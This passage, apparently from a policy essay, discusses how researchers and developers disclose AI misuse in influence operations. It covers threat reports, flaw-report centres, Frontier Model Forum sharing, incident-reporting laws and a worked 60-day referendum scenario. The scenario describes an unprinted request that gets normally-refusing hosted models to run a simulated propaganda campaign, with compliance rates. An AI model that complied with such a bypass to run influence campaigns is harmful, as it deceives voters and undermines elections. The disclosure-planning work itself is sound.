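Developers have since partly answered this question by publishing the misuse they catch. Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists OpenAI threat reports from February 2024 onwards, including several in that first year. The first report on influence operations, published at the end of May 2024, described five networks, with operators from Russia, China, Iran and Israel.

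In MIT Technology Review's *Propagandists are using AI too*, two researchers who study influence operations praised OpenAI's first report and called for such disclosures to become an industry norm. They also wanted AI companies to share data with outsiders, as some social media companies had done. Twitter used to release collections of posts from accounts linked to governments, and Meta shared data with outside partners before it removed a network. This let outsiders check the companies' claims, whereas OpenAI's report gave only summaries and selected examples. Companies can also abandon a voluntary norm. Twitter, now called X, stopped its disclosures after Elon Musk bought it.

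Developers use threat reports to inform the public. Outside evaluators also need a way to report their findings to developers. Longpre and colleagues, who had earlier called for safe harbours, proposed a system of AI flaw reports in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a system could work. A researcher would fill in a standard form and send it to a disclosure centre, which would tag it by model and kind of harm. Meta might then subscribe to reports about Llama 3.3, for instance, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. The centre would also need rules of conduct for evaluators and a safe harbour for those who follow them.

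A centre that passes reports to subscribers would spare the evaluator from finding every affected company. An election authority could subscribe to a tag for elections, though it should receive the warning without the method. A leak becomes more likely as the centre gains subscribers, so the centre would have to decide how much of a report each of them can see.

### What developers tell each other

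In March 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information privately with one another through the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, according to the forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. A request that bypasses a model's safeguards clearly falls under vulnerabilities.

Influence operations fit the other two less well. "Threats" means attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and a marketing firm that pays for its account and asks for forty comments isn't obviously doing either. "Capabilities of concern" could in principle include the ability to run an influence campaign, since the definition refers to large-scale harm to society, but the examples are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and autonomous models.

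The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that its members have shared collections of jailbreaks and security weaknesses, among other things. The Forum has also used their information-sharing agreement to develop resources on risky biological and cyber requests. The report mentions no similar work on influence operations. Commercial interests also shape what companies share. According to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company announced in April 2026 that they would use the Forum to exchange information about Chinese efforts to steal their technology.

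The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says members may use the information they receive only for listed purposes, all meant to make frontier AI safer. Meta develops models and runs Facebook, but under these terms it isn't clear that its Facebook staff could use a tip to remove fake accounts. The Forum is still exploring how to share information with governments, and its published plans don't mention social media platforms or election authorities by name. Companies may well exchange tips informally, but an evaluator can't assume a developer will warn anyone else.

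### Would the law require a report?

The European Union and California require developers to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. These duties don't apply to outside researchers, and the laws' lists of reportable harms don't name influence operations.

| Law | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Would an influence operation count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with deadlines from the code of practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Possibly, if it led to a listed harm such as a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights |
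| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour case | Hardly ever |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergency | An office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Hardly ever |

The European Union's *Article 55* requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets the deadlines for companies that sign it. Signatories have 15 days to report an infringement of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights, even if they only suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model led to it. If the pipeline firm used a model to sort voters by political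 opinion in breach of data protection law, the developer might have to report it. A campaign that only spread misleading comments might not infringe any such obligation.

The European Commission has issued draft guidance on what counts as a serious incident, but the law firm Freshfields says it applies only to a separate duty for high-risk systems. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also published a reporting template for general-purpose models and made clear that filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. This should make developers more willing to report doubtful cases.

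The American definitions are much narrower. Under *California SB 53* (2025), a developer must report harm from a "catastrophic risk" if it passes a threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. A campaign that incited a riot with 60 deaths would pass the threshold but probably not meet the second condition. The other reportable incidents involve stolen or altered weights, loss of control, and models that deceive their developers. New York's amendment, *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has almost identical definitions. The governor signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

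Both states let members of the public report incidents. The offices must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's, so an evaluator has no guarantee that anyone will read hers.

A result from a simulated platform is unlikely to be an incident under any of these laws, because the simulated campaign harmed nobody. The European code may still require the developer to act on it. Signatories must update their risk report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe the case for accepting its risks no longer holds. These grounds can include a better test showing that an earlier assessment was materially wrong. Signatories must then send the updated report to the AI Office within five business days of its approval. An evaluator with strong results on manipulation could therefore send them to both the company and the AI Office.

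The Frontier Model Forum argues for precise definitions of reportable incidents, because too many minor reports would hide the serious ones. Its members would have to file the reports, so they benefit from narrow duties. The argument is still sound for influence operations, since fake accounts appear every day. A duty limited to operations that target an election within the next three months, for example, would produce far fewer reports and might cover the cases where delay does the most harm.

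### Arguments about timing, names and alarm

People who favour early publication point out that platforms and voters can't respond to something they don't know about, and that a secret fix to one model leaves the others open to the same misuse. The case for waiting is strongest when a campaign is already running. A premature announcement lets the operators delete their accounts before investigators have mapped the network, and a hasty finding may be wrong. Both sides can accept a delay with a specific purpose and an end date, such as a week for a platform to save its records, but an open-ended delay "for safety" is much harder to defend.

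Another disagreement is about naming those responsible. The MIT Technology Review article argues that authoritarian governments risk little by running influence operations. Public blame might raise that cost and would tell voters whose interests the campaign serves. But a false accusation could damage an innocent organisation or become a campaign issue itself. If a correct accusation does good worth B, a false one does harm worth H, and p is the probability that the accusation is correct, naming the sponsor is worthwhile when

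p × B > (1 − p) × H, or p > H / (B + H)

If a false accusation does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, investigators should be more than 80% sure before accusing anyone. If they are less sure, they can still name the operation. The table of contents of OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) includes labels such as "Bet Bot" and "Corrupt Comment", which identify an operation without blaming a sponsor. Other investigators can then connect their own evidence to the operation. OpenAI did much the same with Dark Clark, whose parent organisation it couldn't establish.

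Exaggerated warnings can also do harm. The two researchers in MIT Technology Review argue that hype about disinformation can undermine trust in elections by making people think "there are trolls behind every post". Most of the campaigns that OpenAI and Meta disclosed in May 2024 had little impact, as both companies noted. The publicity about GPT-2's dangers apparently got people talking about misuse, which is another reason for restraint. But one network in Meta's report, which seemed to be linked to a political party in Bangladesh, had 3.4 million followers across 98 pages. An investigator who played down every campaign would miss the few that matter. She can avoid both mistakes by reporting how many people saw the material and admitting that she doesn't know how many it persuaded.

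### When a contract decides

A researcher with an ordinary account can decide for herself whom to tell and when, but an evaluator under contract may not be free to. Solaiman and colleagues summarise the agreement that OpenAI used with its GPT-2 partners in 2019. Partners had to submit each manuscript for review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and they couldn't publish without OpenAI's written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. The summary doesn't identify who would settle a dispute about what counts as a safety ground, and it doesn't mention private warnings to platforms or governments. Partners had unlimited liability, so an unauthorised warning would have been risky.

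A 30-day developer review is reasonable for an academic paper, but it would use up half the time before a referendum 60 days away. An evaluator should therefore negotiate a separate right to warn platforms and election authorities in general terms, perhaps after giving the developer 48 hours' notice. In return, she could accept a longer review of the full report.

Even with good terms, an outside researcher may stay quiet about a finding because she wants the next contract. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board, rather than the developer, choose who gets early access to a model, so that auditors needn't fear losing access over unflattering results. Such a board could also rule on disputes over publication.

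### A finding 60 days before the referendum

Suppose a university team with ordinary API accounts finds that one kind of request makes two hosted models run the whole pipeline campaign on a simulated platform. Both models normally refuse. The first developer's model complies in 34 of 40 runs and the second's in 9 of 40, while an open-weight model does the work without any special request. The team has seen no sign that anyone is using the method. The vote is 60 days away, and the team plans its disclosures like this:

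| Day | Who hears | What they receive | What the team withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The two developers | The exact requests, model versions, dates, transcripts and success rates for their own model | The other developer's results |
| 5 | Other developers, including the maker of the open-weight model | A general description of the weakness and an offer to test their models | The exact requests, unless their model proves vulnerable |
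| 7 | Social media platforms | Patterns of account behaviour from the simulation | The requests |
| 10 | The election authority | One page on what could happen, how sure the team is, and whom to call | The requests and the names of the models |
| 30 | The public | The question, an outline of the test, the scores and the developers' replies | The requests, the detailed scoring rubric and any text that is ready to post |

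The team tells the developers first because only they can change the hosted models and search their records for earlier uses of the method. The team spends the first two days having a colleague repeat the test, since a false alarm would waste everyone's time. The platforms can look for fake accounts without seeing the requests. The team contacts the election authority rather than a ministry because the government may be campaigning for one side.

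Publishing on day 30 leaves journalists and other researchers a month to check the claims. A developer can have another week if it is already testing a fix and its records show no misuse. Publication need not wait for a fix to the open-weight model, since nobody can fix the copies already in circulation.

Any of these events would bring the public warning forward:

- evidence of a real campaign of this kind
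- publication of the method by someone else
- no reply from a developer within five days, or a refusal to act

Only the second would weaken the case for keeping the method private. If the team had made its discovery a week before the vote, it would have told the developers, the platforms and the election authority on the same day. It would have warned the public only if a campaign had already been under way, because voters could have done little with news of a theoretical danger and nobody would have had time to check it.

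On day 18, a platform finds 40 accounts that pose as local farmers. The first developer matches some of their posts to three customers, so the campaign is real. But it isn't evidence that the weakness matters in practice, because the customers had asked for ordinary short comments and never used the team's method. The platform saves its records and removes the accounts on day 20. The next day, the team and the platform announce that the 40 accounts were false, that their posts had about 6,000 views, and that nobody knows whether they changed any votes. The customers' payments lead to a marketing firm, but the announcement names no sponsor because the team is only 60% sure who hired the firm, which is below its 80% threshold.

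By day 30, the first developer has cut its model's compliance from 34 runs in 40 to one. The team notes in its report that one success in 40 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 11%. The second developer has changed nothing. The team publishes that model's score but withholds its name until after the vote, because naming it would show operators which model to use and wouldn't help voters.

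After the vote, the team names the second developer, and the platform gives vetted researchers the posts from the removed accounts. The first developer keeps the customers' records, except what it must hand over by law. The exact requests stay with the developers and one outside reviewer, and after six months the team decides whether they are still worth keeping secret.
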